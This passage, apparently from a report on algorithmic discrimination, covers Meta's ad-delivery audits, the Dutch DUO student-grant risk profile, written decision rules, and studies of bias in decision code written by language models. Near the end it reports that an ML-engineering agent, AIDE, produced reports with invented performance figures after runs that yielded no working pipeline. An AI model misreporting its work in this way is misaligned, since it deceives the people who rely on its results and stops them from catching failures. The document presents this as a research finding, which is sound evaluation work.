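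Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, measured the effects of an advert's budget and content separately. When they ran identical adverts targeted at the same audience, those with very low budgets reached viewers who were over 55% male, and those with high budgets reached viewers who were under 45% male. When they varied the content but kept the targeting the same, adverts for lumber jobs reached viewers who were up to 90% male, and adverts for supermarket cashiers reached viewers who were 85% female.

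Part of this skew came from Facebook's own predictions. The researchers made stereotypically male and female pictures over 98% transparent, so that people saw only a white square, but Facebook still delivered the adverts differently. Since users could not have reacted to the pictures, the platform had apparently classified them automatically and predicted which group would respond. These predictions encoded a stereotype in the objective, whereas the science advert's delivery depended on what retailers would pay.

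### Recent audits of advert delivery

In 2022 Meta, Facebook's owner, settled a case with the US Department of Justice and agreed to correct the delivery of housing adverts. Its system adjusts bids while an advert runs, to reduce this measure:

variance = ½ × Σ |group's eligible share − group's delivered share|

A group's eligible share is its share of all the adverts that the eligible users recently saw. If this share is 50% for each sex but men receive 40% of the views and women 60%, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1), or 10%.

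Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, tested the correction by running the same advert twice, once declared as housing and once not. They made 36 such comparisons, half for race and half for sex. In all 18 race comparisons, the variance exceeded 10% without the correction and was below 10% with it. The researchers had to estimate the eligible shares from the average delivery of the corrected adverts, so those adverts' low variance is partly a result of the method. The raw delivery figures are more convincing. For a hair-product advert, the share of Black viewers was 60–65% without the correction and 43–44% with it.

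Meta says it also applies the correction to job and credit adverts, but when the researchers declared the same advert in those categories, the share of Black viewers was still 55–60%. Across all 36 comparisons, the correction reduced the number of people reached by 9.82% on average and raised the cost of reaching each person by 12.02%. In four of six comparisons for the hair-product advert, both groups saw less of it. The settlement permits this because compliance is measured by views, not by the number of people reached, so showing an advert once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as perfectly equal.

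The measure also excludes views by users whose gender is unknown, the problem that *Into the Unknown* (2026) addresses. If 400 of 1,000 views are by men, 300 by women and 300 by users of unknown gender, women's true share could be anywhere from 30% to 60%.

In Europe, the campaign group Global Witness paid to run ads for real vacancies on Facebook, with neutral images and wording, and found that the ads' delivery differed by sex (Anadolu Ajansı, *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*). In February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Meta had discriminated indirectly (MediaLaws, *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*). The institute said that Facebook mainly showed women "typically female professions" (Dotto, 2025, *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights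 body rules*).

### One threshold, different scores

A threshold can distribute errors unevenly even if the scores are accurate and the groups have the same base rate. Suppose 1,000 long-term residents and 1,000 newcomers apply for income support in the hypothetical city, and 20% of each group have made an error. The city knows more about the long-term residents, so the model can distinguish among them better. It gives 200 long-term residents a score of 60% and 800 a score of 10%. It gives 500 newcomers a score of 30% and 500 a score of 10%. All the scores match the true risks.

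| | Threshold 50%: residents | Threshold 50%: newcomers | Threshold 25%: residents | Threshold 25%: newcomers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged correctly | 120 | 0 | 120 | 150 |
| Flagged wrongly | 80 | 0 | 80 | 350 |
| False positive rate | 10% | 0% | 10% | 44% |
| False discovery rate | 40% | None flagged | 40% | 70% |
| Errors missed | 80 | 200 | 80 | 50 |

At a threshold of 50%, the city investigates only residents. Lowering the threshold to 25% adds 500 newcomers, most of whom are investigated needlessly. The city might have lowered it only because it hired more investigators. If a high score brought extra help instead of an investigation, the 50% threshold would exclude every newcomer from that help.

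Separate thresholds for each group could bring some of these rates closer together, but the city would then treat two people with the same score differently because of their group. Better information about newcomers would make their scores differ more from one another and reduce the problem without separate thresholds.

### Isolating one choice

An auditor who can retrain a model can measure what a single setting does:

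1. Keep the data fixed, including which files are for training and which are for testing.
2. Change one setting, such as the regularisation penalty.
3. Train both versions with several random seeds. A seed is a number that fixes the chance elements of training, such as the starting weights and the order of the files.
4. Compare each group's error rates on the test files, seed by seed.

Suppose the auditor records the gap between two groups' false positive rates, in percentage points:

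| Seed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old penalty | 8.1 | 9.4 | 7.6 | 10.2 | 8.7 | 8.8 |
| New penalty | 6.9 | 9.0 | 7.4 | 8.1 | 7.1 | 7.7 |
| Reduction | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 1.1 |

The new penalty narrows the gap by 1.1 points on average, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.1 to 2.1. An auditor who had trained each version once, with different seeds, might have compared 7.6 with 9.0 and concluded that the new penalty widened the gap. The confidence interval covers only random variation in training. To find out whether the result would hold for other applicants, the auditor also has to account for random variation in which people are in the test files.

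A standard logistic regression gives the same result whatever the seed, so the auditor would redraw the training files at random instead. A stronger penalty pulls scores towards the average, so the old threshold may flag a different number of people. Comparing the versions at the same selection rate separates changes in ranking from changes in how many people the system flags.

### Comparing many combinations

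Testing one setting at a time can miss effects that appear only when settings are combined. A strong penalty might do little harm in a model trained for a long time but much more in one whose training stopped early. *One Model Many Scores* (2023) proposes a multiverse analysis, which lists the plausible options for each decision, runs the combinations and examines which decisions affect the fairness scores. Six decisions with three options each already give 729 combinations.

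Multiverse analysis covers decisions about evaluation as well as design. In a case study on predicting public health coverage, evaluation choices alone produced vastly different fairness scores for the same model. For example, suppose a system's false positive rate is 10% for the majority, 30% for one minority and 10% for another minority of the same size. The gap between the majority and the first minority is 20 percentage points, but merging the two minorities reduces it to 10 without any change to the system. An agency that wanted its system to look fair could report only the merged comparison, whereas a multiverse analysis would include both.

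### Less discriminatory alternatives

Such a comparison may reveal a model that does the agency's job equally well with a smaller disparity. American discrimination lawyers call this a less discriminatory alternative. The hypothetical city's first model correctly classified 1,670 of 2,000 applications, or 83.5%. Suppose its engineers change one setting and obtain another model with the same accuracy:

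| | First model: local / abroad | Alternative: local / abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Errors found | 60 / 160 | 70 / 150 |
| People wrongly flagged | 90 / 160 | 110 / 140 |
| False positive rate | 10% / 20% | 12.2% / 17.5% |
| False discovery rate | 60% / 50% | 61.1% / 48.3% |

Both models find 220 errors and wrongly flag 250 people. The alternative nearly halves the gap in false positive rates, so the city cannot justify the larger gap by the number of errors found.

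A wide search can find a model that looks fairer only by luck. Suppose an agency tests 100 models that all have false positive rates of 10% for one group and 15% for another, and the test files contain about 550 people without errors from each group. Each model's measured gap will typically be off by about two percentage points. If these deviations were independent, the smallest of the 100 measured gaps would be close to zero on average, although every true gap is five points. In practice the models are tested on the same files, so their deviations are related and the effect of luck is usually weaker. As in a search for proxies, the agency can guard against it by checking the result on files it has not used before.

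A search can hide a trade-off even when its results are checked on new files. In the table above, 20 fewer people born abroad and 20 more people born locally are wrongly flagged. The gap in false discovery rates also widens, from 10 to 12.8 points. An agency that reported only equal accuracy and a smaller gap in false positive rates would conceal both changes. To avoid this, it can decide before the search how much accuracy it would give up and which disparities matter most, then publish every group's results for all the serious candidates. People who disagree with its choice can then see how each group would have fared under the alternatives.

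Searching for fairer model settings may also yield little. Demelius and colleagues note that settings with similar accuracy can differ considerably in fairness, but the differences were small among their most accurate privately trained models. Choosing settings for fairness as well as accuracy would probably have gained little there.

Sometimes a different design is the better alternative. Imana and colleagues tested a method that splits an advert's budget instead of adjusting its bids. It reached more people in every group than Meta's correction did, at a lower cost. Lambrecht and Tucker had tried something similar, running separate campaigns for men and women, but Facebook rejected the advert because US law prohibits aiming a job advert at only one sex.

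## Decision rules written by people

Some automated decision systems follow rules in which an official or programmer has set out who counts as a risk and by how much, and learn nothing from past cases. Such a system may have no training data to correct, and anyone who can read the rule can see what it does. But a short, public rule of this kind was in use in the Netherlands for 11 years before anyone measured its effect on students with a migration background.

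### The Dutch student-grant profile

Dutch students who live away from their parents receive a larger grant than those who live at home, and some claim it without having moved out. From 2012 to 2023 the student finance agency, DUO, gave every recipient of the larger grant a risk score and used the scores to help choose whom to visit. Inspectors visited almost 27,000 students in that time, and DUO accused almost 10,000 of fraud, according to DutchNews.nl (2024). An accused student had to repay about €2,000 for each year of the grant and could be fined up to half that amount for a first offence.

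The score depended on a student's type of education, age and distance from their parents' address. Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, which also tests a tool for finding bias without data on ethnicity, give the formula:

score = R₁ × (R₂ + R₃)

R₁ is a factor for education: 1.2 for the two lower levels of vocational training, 1.1 for the two upper levels, 1.0 for higher professional education and 0.8 for university. R₂ comes from a table that combines age and distance from the parents, and gives more points to younger students and those who live closer to their parents. R₃ adds up to 30 points for some students over 20, depending partly on how long they have lived away from home. A score of 80 or more meant very high risk, 60 to 79 high, 40 to 59 medium, 20 to 39 low and 1 to 19 very low.

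A 20-year-old on a level 2 vocational course who rents a room 6 km from her parents gets 65 points from the table. Her R₃ is zero, and her score is 1.2 × 65 = 78. The other rows change one fact about her at a time.

| Student | Calculation | Score | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 1.2 × 65 | 78 | High |
| At university | 0.8 × 65 | 52 | Medium |
| Room 12 km from her parents | 1.2 × 40 | 48 | Medium |
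| Aged 25 and newly moved out | 1.2 × 35 | 42 | Medium |
| Parents' address unknown | 1.2 × 0 | 0 | Unknown |

Any one of these changes takes her out of the high-risk category, though none is evidence of whether she sleeps in the room she rents. The education factor multiplies the other points, so it makes the largest difference for students who already score highly. Among 18-year-olds living within a kilometre of their parents, a level 2 student scores 120 and a university student 80. For those living more than 50 km away, the scores are 24 and 16.

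### The reasoning behind the points

Amnesty International's *Profiled Without Protection* reports that DUO believed that younger students and those in "lower" education moved out less often, and that students registered near their parents were more likely to be living with them. The inference has some logic, because a group that moves out less often can have a larger share of false claims even if its members are no less honest. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 university students live away from home, but only 200 of 1,000 vocational students do, and that 2% of those at home in each group falsely claim the larger grant for living away. Then 10 of the 510 claims from university students are false (2%), compared with 16 of the 216 from vocational students (7.4%).

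The argument depends on students at home in both groups being equally likely to cheat, and DUO had little evidence that they were. The profile grew out of a pilot with municipalities and social-fraud investigators. *Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024), a study DUO commissioned from the Dutch non-profit Algorithm Audit, traces the criteria to workshops in 2010, where staff relied on experience, "common sense" and a manual search of student lists. They had noticed, for example, families who registered their children at each other's addresses. DUO then set the weights using data on 934 students, but nobody could later establish how it had put together the control group.

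Algorithm Audit checked the criteria against random samples of 387 students in 2014 and 293 in 2017. Certain distances were consistently linked to misuse. Age was not, and education was linked to it in 2014 but not in 2017. The assumption about distance had some support, though not at the level of detail in the points table. The assumptions about age and education remained largely unproven.

DUO's best defence was its success rate. In 2014, inspectors found misuse in 38.9% of the cases that the full selection process produced, compared with 3.6% of the random sample. The process as a whole was therefore far better than chance at finding cases that DUO would treat as misuse. But the education factor may have contributed nothing to this result, because caseworkers also examined each student's circumstances before they ordered a visit. DUO could have tested the factor by comparing how well the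 scores performed on a random sample with and without it.

### Why the score tracked migration background

DUO did not hold data on students' origins. In June 2023 journalists reported that 367 of 376 students represented by lawyers in disputes with the agency had a migration background. These students were not a random sample of those DUO checked, so the figure was a reason to investigate but could not measure the disparity. Statistics Netherlands then matched DUO's files to its own records and released totals covering more than 300,000 grant recipients. Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) analyses these totals, counting students as having a non-European migration background if they or at least one parent were born outside Europe.

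In 2014 these students made up 22% of all recipients, but 63.3% of those in the two lower levels of vocational training and only 13.2% of those at university. Dutch schools sort children into tracks from about age 12, partly on a teacher's assessment, so the education factor also reflected the results of that sorting. The distance factor showed a similar pattern. These students made up over 40% of recipients living within a kilometre of their parents but in a different postcode, and 11.1% of those living more than 50 km away. This may be because many migrant families live in large cities, where a student can find both a course and a room nearby.

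Age partly offset the other two effects, because the profile gave older students fewer points and recipients over 24 more often had a non-European background. Students with a non-European background were still 2.0 times as likely as students of Dutch origin to receive a high or very high score.

In 2019 the same ratio was 0.9, but an auditor who looked only at that figure would have missed unequal treatment because the address records were incomplete. By then most recipients were vocational students, because the government had replaced the grant with a loan for new students in higher education. The parents' address was also unknown for many students born outside Europe, including refugees, and the formula gave all of them a score of zero. If students with unknown risk are left out, the published totals imply that about 48% of the remaining students with a non-European background were labelled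 high risk, against 34% of everyone else.

### What caseworkers added

A high score put a student near the top of a list, and a caseworker then decided whether to order a visit. In 2014, students with a non-European background were 6.2 times as likely to be chosen as those of Dutch origin. The ratio was 5.5 among students with a high-risk label and 1.8 among those with a low-risk label. If caseworkers had picked at random from the high-risk students, the overall ratio would still have been about 2.

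The caseworkers also had written instructions to look for students who lived near their parents, with a relative, or in a home with many residents for its size, and to pass over student houses, couples and people living alone. Living with an aunt or brother counted as a warning sign, although the law allows such students to claim the larger grant. Distance from the parents' home counted twice, once in the score and again in the instructions. Recipients in the same postcode as their parents had 3.7 times the average score but 8.3 times the average chance of a visit.

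The lists showed names, so prejudice could also have influenced the selections. Algorithm Audit found no sign that individual officials were prejudiced, but it had not set out to explain how the disparity arose. The instructions alone are enough reason to expect some disparity. Measuring how much of it they caused would require knowing the reason for each selection, and the selection procedure followed no uniform protocol.

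### Findings, apology and repayments

The education minister stopped using the profile in June 2023 and commissioned a study from the accountancy firm PwC. PwC found that parts of the selection model lacked substantiation and that DUO had not maintained them well, according to a written answer to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament. On 1 March 2024 the government acknowledged indirect discrimination and apologised. The national statistics arrived two months later, and the minister told parliament that the bias seemed worse than the government had thought, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought*.

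In findings published on 11 November 2024, the Dutch data protection authority concluded that the criteria rested on "experience and common sense" and that DUO had distinguished between students without an objective justification, in breach of European data protection law (DataGuidance's *Netherlands*). Amnesty International argues that the profile also discriminated by socio-economic status, because it marked vocational students as less trustworthy, and that neither the government nor the authority examined this properly.

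The same month, the government announced that it would reverse every financial penalty that had resulted from the profile between 2012 and June 2023. Holstege and colleagues put the cost of the compensation plan at €61 million. DUO analysed about 10,000 files and began repayments in September 2025, starting with the simplest cases, according to the education ministry's *Stand van de Uitvoering OCW 2026* (Ministerie van OCW, 2026). Some former students have since fallen behind on other debts to the agency, and DUO has no current contact details for others. The ministry planned to start handling claims for further damage after the summer of 2026 and finish in 2030.

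### A lender's rejection rule

A written rule can also work alongside a statistical model. In July 2025, the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, an American student lender. The state alleged that Earnest had automatically rejected applicants who did not have at least permanent residence (a green card), which risked discrimination by national origin. It also alleged that Earnest's underwriting had used the loan default rate at an applicant's college, which put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage in approvals and loan terms. According to the state, Earnest had failed to test its models for such disparities.

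Earnest settled without admitting these allegations, so the settlement does not establish that its lending was discriminatory. The company agreed to make the payment and adopt new controls, including fair-lending tests.

The two criteria raise different problems. A lender might reject people without permanent residence because it would struggle to collect a debt from someone who had left the country. But an absolute rule prevents a strong income or a long repayment record from counting, and retraining the model would not remove the rule. Using a college's default rate means judging applicants by earlier students, much as schools' past results limited British pupils' grades in 2020. Suppose a lender deducts three points for each percentage point of a college's default rate. A graduate of a college with a 12% rate then scores 24 points less than one from a college with a 4% rate, even if they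 have the same salary and have never missed a payment. The lender could better defend the deduction by showing that the college's rate still predicted default among people with otherwise similar finances.

### Premises about ordinary life

Programmers also have to define everyday categories, such as who is a child or what counts as income. In July 2020 a TUI flight left Birmingham for Majorca with a load sheet that understated its weight by more than 1,200 kg. Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch found that the software had treated 38 women with the title "Miss" as children, assigning each a standard weight of 35 kg instead of 69 kg. In the country where the programmers worked, "Miss" meant a girl and "Ms" an adult woman. The aircraft took off with slightly less thrust than it should have, but the investigators concluded that this had not compromised safety.

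The investigators' account suggests that the mistake came from a naming convention that did not hold in Britain. Although the mistake could affect only women, someone could have written the rule without believing anything about what women are like, so it need not reflect a sexist stereotype. Correcting the meaning of one title would fix the rule.

South Africa's social security agency treats bank deposits as income when it vets applicants for the Social Relief of Distress grant, a small monthly payment to adults with almost no means. It checks official databases and asks banks whether deposits into applicants' accounts exceeded a limit, which was 624 rand a month. If a woman with no income receives 700 rand from her sister to buy school shoes for a nephew, the bank check will put her over the limit. In January 2025 the High Court in Pretoria ruled against several parts of the scheme, including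 its broad definition of income and its reliance on such checks. The government sought to appeal.

The deposit rule does not mention ethnicity or sex, and the court case was about access to social assistance, so the rule isn't evidence of a group stereotype. It is still likely to be hardest on people who share money within a family or hold it for someone else. If those people belong disproportionately to a protected group, the rule may discriminate indirectly, but showing this would require rejection rates for each group.

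### How written rules escape review

A written rule may lack the dataset and test score that a reviewer could ask about for a fitted model. Algorithm Audit reviewed more than 125 DUO documents and held two workshops with staff, but found no full explanation of why the agency had chosen its three criteria. Without a recorded reason, a reviewer cannot tell which evidence would count against a rule, or when changed circumstances have made it obsolete. After new students in higher education lost the grant in 2015, DUO considered revising the profile but kept it.

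Publishing the rule did not solve this. The criteria had appeared in letters to parliament and in court rulings since 2012, and Algorithm Audit found no sign that parliament, auditors, journalists or lawyers had warned DUO about bias in them. Amnesty International partly disagrees, reporting that employees and lawyers raised concerns that DUO failed to investigate properly. DUO reviewed the profile in 2019, after the childcare benefits scandal, but checked only for direct discrimination and found none because nationality and ethnicity were not among the criteria. Someone reading the formula could not see the correlations, which became measurable only when the statistics office added data on origin.

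DUO's random checks could have served as a control group, but the samples were small and DUO used them mainly to estimate how much misuse there was. About 85 of the 387 students in the 2014 sample would have had a non-European background. At the overall misuse rate of 3.6%, about three of those 85 would have been offenders, too few to show whether the group's true rate differs from other students'.

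The results of targeted checks can then seem to confirm the rule. Suppose that 4% of students misuse the grant in each of two groups of 10,000. An agency randomly checks 900 students in the first group and 100 in the second, and catches 36 offenders in the first and 4 in the second. The first group now contains 90% of known offenders. If the agency distributes its next 1,000 checks in proportion to the offenders it caught, it will again make 900 and 100, and the imbalance can continue indefinitely even though both groups misuse the grant at the same rate. The agency could discover the mistake by comparing the share of checks that caught an offender, which is 4% in both groups.

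DUO's figures are harder to interpret because the share of checks that found misuse differed between groups. In 2014, students with a non-European background accounted for 86.3% of detected misuse, which Algorithm Audit attributes largely to excessive checking of the group. The published totals also imply that about 60% of visits to these students found misuse, against 17% of visits to everyone else. More checking explains why so many of the detected offenders came from this group, but it would not alone make each visit more likely to find misuse.

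Some of the difference in recorded misuse may reflect real behaviour. Some may come from whom the caseworkers chose, since about 88% of the selected students with a non-European background had a high-risk label, compared with 54% of the others. The findings of misuse are also uncertain. After a change in the law, DUO had to show only that it was plausible that a student did not live at the registered address, and inspectors could rely on neighbours' statements. Students won about a quarter of the cases that reached court. If inspectors doubted some students more readily than others, that doubt would appear in the records as misuse. Researchers could not test this with the statistics, which did not cover how inspectors conducted the visits.

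Targeted checks also leave the rest of the population unexamined. A student who registers at a friend's address 80 km away gets few points and is rarely visited, so this way of cheating hardly appears in the files. Algorithm Audit found that some students whom DUO caught had low scores because they were registered far from their parents. A new model fitted to these files would reproduce DUO's choices about where to look, as Amsterdam's model reproduced those of the city's caseworkers.

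The ministry is preparing a new risk model but says it does not have enough clean, reliable data from past checks to validate one. DUO has selected students at random since June 2023, which avoids the problem but produces evidence slowly. At the misuse rates in the earlier samples, it would have to check about 2,700 students to find 100 cases. It has also tried asking randomly chosen students for a document such as a rental contract, and many sent one. If DUO visits only those whose documents leave doubt, it can build a large sample with far fewer home visits.

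## Decision code written by language models

DUO's staff arrived at their criteria in workshops. A programmer can now get a comparable rule in seconds by describing the task to a language model and asking for code. The model may write a generalisation about a group into that code. The code then runs without the model, so later improvements to the model will not change it.

### A condition and a list of inputs

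Suppose a programmer at the hypothetical city gives a language model the questions on the application form and asks for a function that picks out applications to check. The model might write:

```
def needs_check(applicant):
    points = 0
    if applicant.income_varies:
        points = points + 2
    if applicant.sex == "male":
        points = points + 1
    return points >= 3
```

Anyone who can read code can see why a man with a variable income gets three points, which triggers a check, while a woman with the same income gets two, which does not.

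The programmer might instead ask for a machine-learning pipeline, code that fits a statistical model to past files:

```
inputs = ["income", "rent", "household_size", "sex"]
model = LogisticRegression()
model.fit(past_files[inputs], past_files["error_found"])
```

No line of this code treats men and women differently. The fitting program will calculate a weight for sex from the files, and nobody can tell by reading the code whether that weight will be large or close to zero.

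### The Code Bias Score

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Testing and Mitigation in LLM-based Code Generation*, proposed a definition that suits the first kind of code. A function is biased with respect to an attribute if changing that attribute alone, from v₁ to v₂, can change the output:

Func(other inputs, v₁) ≠ Func(other inputs, v₂)

"Bias Testing and Mitigation in LLM-based Code Generation" tested five models on 334 coding tasks concerning income, employment and health insurance. Its Code Bias Score is the share of generated functions that are biased. GPT-4, for example, wrote a function for judging employability that favoured candidates aged 30 to 50. GPT-4-turbo's code was biased by age in 52.1% of tasks when it made one attempt at each. When it made five, at least one attempt was biased in 84.1% of tasks, so finding no bias in one version of a function doesn't show that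 the next version will be unbiased.

Later researchers kept the name of the score but changed what counts as biased, so scores from different studies are seldom comparable.

### Which inputs the models keep

In *From If-Statements to ML Pipelines*, Bui, Heilmann and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on seven datasets common in fairness research, covering subjects such as credit, reoffending and the bar exam. They prepared 50 versions of the task for each dataset and asked for solutions both as conditional statements, like the city's first function, and as pipelines. They counted code as biased if it used a sensitive attribute, such as race, sex or age, to make its prediction.

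Each prompt listed attributes that the model could use. These included sensitive attributes, ordinary ones such as savings, and three irrelevant ones: an ID number, a favourite colour and a favourite prime number. Another language model then identified the attributes that influenced each prediction, and its answers matched a researcher's reading in 98% of 126 samples.

Sensitive attributes appeared on average in 88.3% of pipelines and 58.7% of conditional statements (figures from the body of the paper; 87.7% and 59.2% in the abstract). Llama 3.3 70B kept 89.1% of the sensitive attributes in its pipelines but only 11.0% of the irrelevant ones.

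The researchers conclude that the models included sensitive attributes deliberately. The contrast shows that the models were selecting attributes, but the prompt also restricted them to "useful" ones. Few people would expect a favourite colour to predict loan repayment, whereas age might, so a model that kept whatever looked predictive would produce the same pattern. Comparing sensitive attributes with ordinary ones of similar predictive value would better test whether models treat sensitive ones differently.

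The gap between pipelines and conditional statements may partly reflect the effort of writing each. Adding an attribute to a pipeline takes one more word in a list, while adding one to a conditional statement takes a new rule. When given five non-sensitive attributes, Llama used the sensitive ones in 90% of conditional statements and 95% of pipelines. When given 90 non-sensitive attributes, it used the sensitive ones in only 20% of conditional statements but still in 93% of pipelines.

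Asking for unbiased code in general terms achieved little. The table shows how often sensitive attributes appeared in three models' pipelines under different instructions.

| Instruction | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen2.5 72B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.1% | 78.7% | 71.2% |
| Avoid biased code | 85.7% | 74.3% | 82.9% |
| Do not use sensitive attributes | 57.1% | 38.1% | 58.6% |
| The same, thinking step by step | 45.6% | 40.4% | 41.3% |
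| Do not use race, sex, age and other named attributes | 4.2% | 2.9% | 9.3% |

Naming the attributes worked far better, though a smaller model, CodeGemma 7B, still used them 76.2% of the time. This approach also requires the programmer to know in advance which attributes to name.

### From inclusion to changed decisions

Including a sensitive attribute creates a risk of discrimination but does not show that harm occurred. Bui and colleagues, who did not run the code, acknowledge this. A fitted model might give sex almost no weight. Some methods use sensitive attributes during training to reduce disparities, but the researchers read 180 of the pipelines and found none that did so.

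In *Measuring and Mitigating Bias in Code Generated by Large Language Models*, Chen, Tang and Storer (2026) had GPT-4o and Gemini write 100 decision functions for each dataset and prompt, then ran each function on real records with one attribute changed. They called a function biased if the change altered the decision for more than 10% of people. This cut-off is lenient, since a function could treat 90 people in 1,000 differently because of their sex and still pass.

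The wording of the prompt had a large effect on bias. When the prompt required GPT-4o to use every attribute, 62% of the credit functions were biased by sex. The share fell to 21% when the model could choose which attributes to use, and to 1% when the researchers asked which attributes the task needed before showing it the list. But asking first also raised the share biased by race from 7% to 80% in functions predicting reoffending. When the prompt named the protected attribute and explained the concern, no function was biased by this measure on any of the three datasets.

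Code can score zero and still rely on proxies, such as "husband" in the US census data. The test used by Chen and colleagues changes only sex, so a function that ignored sex but gave husbands an extra point would pass.

Leaving out a protected characteristic does not guarantee equal accuracy either. In a small study of skin-cancer detection, *Be Fair! Can Machine Learning Engineering Agents Adhere to Fairness Constraints?*, Richter, Stoyanovich and Schelter (2026) tested two agents that use language models to write and improve whole pipelines. When the instructions did not explain what fairness meant, one agent, AIDE, wrote pipelines that never read the skin-tone column. These pipelines still varied more in accuracy between skin tones than the best expert-written pipeline did. More detailed instructions led AIDE to reweight the images by skin tone, but this did not help. For the darkest skin,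 the pipelines were often little better than chance at telling malignant from benign lesions.

### Reviewing and repairing the code

One way to repair a biased function is to test it and give the language model the results. Huang and colleagues reduced GPT-4's bias score from 59.9% to 4.8% this way, but many programmers don't have such tests.

In *Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code*, Rabbi, Ling and colleagues (2026) designed a method that relies on reading the code. Their benchmark has 343 tasks, such as deciding who qualifies for a benefit or is suited to journalism, and covers seven characteristics, including age, religion and employment status. They scored functions with paired tests. Four older models produced biased code in 28% to 61% of cases.

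The repair method gives separate jobs to several copies of a language model:

1. One copy reads the task and divides the attributes into required and restricted. Anything the task does not clearly need is restricted.
2. Another writes the function.
3. Reviewers look for ordinary faults, conditions that use a restricted attribute, and required attributes that are missing.
4. A repairer rewrites the function, and the review starts again, for up to three rounds.

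With GPT-3.5 doing every job, the method reduced the number of biased functions from 166 to 58 out of 343. The functions also became better at using the required attributes. But 57 of the remaining 58 were biased by employment status, down from only 76 at the start.

Rabbi and colleagues suggest that these conditions are often indirect, inferred from general knowledge without explicit reference to the attribute. This cannot be the whole explanation, because their test changes only the employment-status field, and a function's output can change only if the function reads that field. They also suggest, more convincingly, that the reviewer accepts employment status because it seems relevant alongside income, as it may be for some benefits. The test would miss proxies for employment status, and the reviewer could miss them too if the task seemed to need them.

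General instructions to be fair sometimes increased bias. Asking GPT-3.5 to think step by step and "ensure fairness" raised its bias score from 60.6% to 72.7%. Chen and colleagues' step-by-step prompt, which asked which attributes were necessary and which to avoid, cut the share of GPT-4o's income functions that were biased by sex from 78% to 5%, though the share biased by age barely changed. The more specific question probably helped, but the two teams used different models and tests.

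### When the model reasons first

Many newer language models write out their reasoning before they answer. *How Reasoning Shapes Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code?* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined whether this makes their code fairer. It used tasks on hiring, college admissions and medical treatment from *FairCoder* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2025), and counted a program as biased if it gave different groups different points. Across nine models, reasoning lowered the average share of biased programs from 64% to 40%.

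Most of that improvement came from models whose code got worse, as scored by PyLint, a tool that checks for errors and poor style. In four models, reasoning reduced the quality score by 24% to 70%, and the average share of biased programs fell from about 68% to 21%. In the other five, quality changed little or rose, and the average share fell only from 61% to 56%. Some of the apparent gain in fairness may therefore come from programs that are too broken to award points at all, and so cannot award them unequally.

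Biased reasoning usually led to biased code, but sound reasoning did not always prevent it. In one case the model's reasoning included a reminder not to disadvantage any group, but the function it then wrote gave an extra point to applicants who were male or from an under-represented race. The measure counts any such difference as bias, including points meant to increase diversity. Du and colleagues found that GPT models sometimes gave women extra points, with increasing diversity as the stated reason.

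Sun and colleagues also built a detector for biased reasoning and had another model rewrite the flagged passages before the code was generated. On the *FairCoder* tasks, this reduced the average share of biased programs across five models from 56% to 9%. On 32 unfamiliar tasks from *Bias Unveiled* (2024), which introduced an earlier version of the 343-task benchmark, it reduced one model's share only from 60.0% to 54.4%. Among 320 programs, a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

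### Which models the evidence covers

The newest model in these studies of decision code is GPT-5 Mini, from 2025. Bui and colleagues included it in their main comparison but not in their tests of different instructions. Rabbi and colleagues used models from 2024 or earlier, and the largest model that Sun and colleagues tested had 32 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026), in *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get*, tested the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, but they studied whether details about the user affect answers to purely technical problems. Other researchers may have tested newer models on decision code, but these percentages should not be taken as estimates for the leading models of late 2026.

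A model's score also depends on its settings. When Rabbi and colleagues reduced the randomness in CodeLlama 70B's answers, its score rose from 28.5% to 65.2%. An agency that wants to know how often its coding assistant writes biased functions has to test that assistant with the prompts and settings the agency uses.

### What a code reviewer should check

A reviewer should begin with the prompt, because it shows which attributes the programmer gave the language model. If the city pasted in every question on its form, the model could write code that used a person's sex whether or not the task required it. The programmer can prevent this by including only the necessary fields, and the reviewer can ask why each one is there.

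The reviewer next traces each attribute through the code to the decision. Searching for the word "sex" can mislead, because a pipeline may load that column and later drop it, or use "husband" instead. Another language model can help with the search, but it may share the assumptions of the model that wrote the code, as the missed employment-status conditions suggest. For a pipeline, the reviewer also needs the fitted model, because the code alone does not show how much weight each input received.

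Tests written by the same language model as the code need to be checked separately. Du and colleagues asked 11 models to write test cases for functions that measured traits or the risk of an illness. Nine of the models scored worse for fairness on these tests than on the functions they wrote, although the subjects also differed. When asked for a high-risk case of HIV, the models often made the person a Black man.

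A biased test can keep a biased rule in place. Suppose the language model writes a test for the city's first function that expects a man with a variable income to be checked, and the function passes. If a programmer later deletes the line about sex, the man's score falls to two and the test fails, which makes the correction look like a mistake. The reviewer can catch this by asking what in the city's policy justifies each expected result.

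The reviewer should also run the tests instead of relying on a report that they passed. Richter and colleagues found that some of AIDE's runs ended without a working pipeline, but the agent still produced reports with invented performance figures.

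## Inspecting documents, code and models

A programmer reviewing her own agency's code can open every file, but journalists, claimants and outside auditors see only what the agency gives them. The questions they can answer therefore depend on which files they get.

### Levels of access

| Material | What an auditor can learn | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | The stated purpose, target, inputs and safeguards | Whether the system works as described |
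| Source code | Written rules, exclusions, defaults and training settings | The weights, if the code fits a model to files kept elsewhere |
| Runnable model | The score for any person, real or invented | How common such people are, and whether the scores are right |
| Training data | Who is in the files, which inputs go together and, with labels, what officials recorded | What happens to people scored later |
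| Live logs | Whom the system flagged, what officials did next and what they found | Why the system flagged them |

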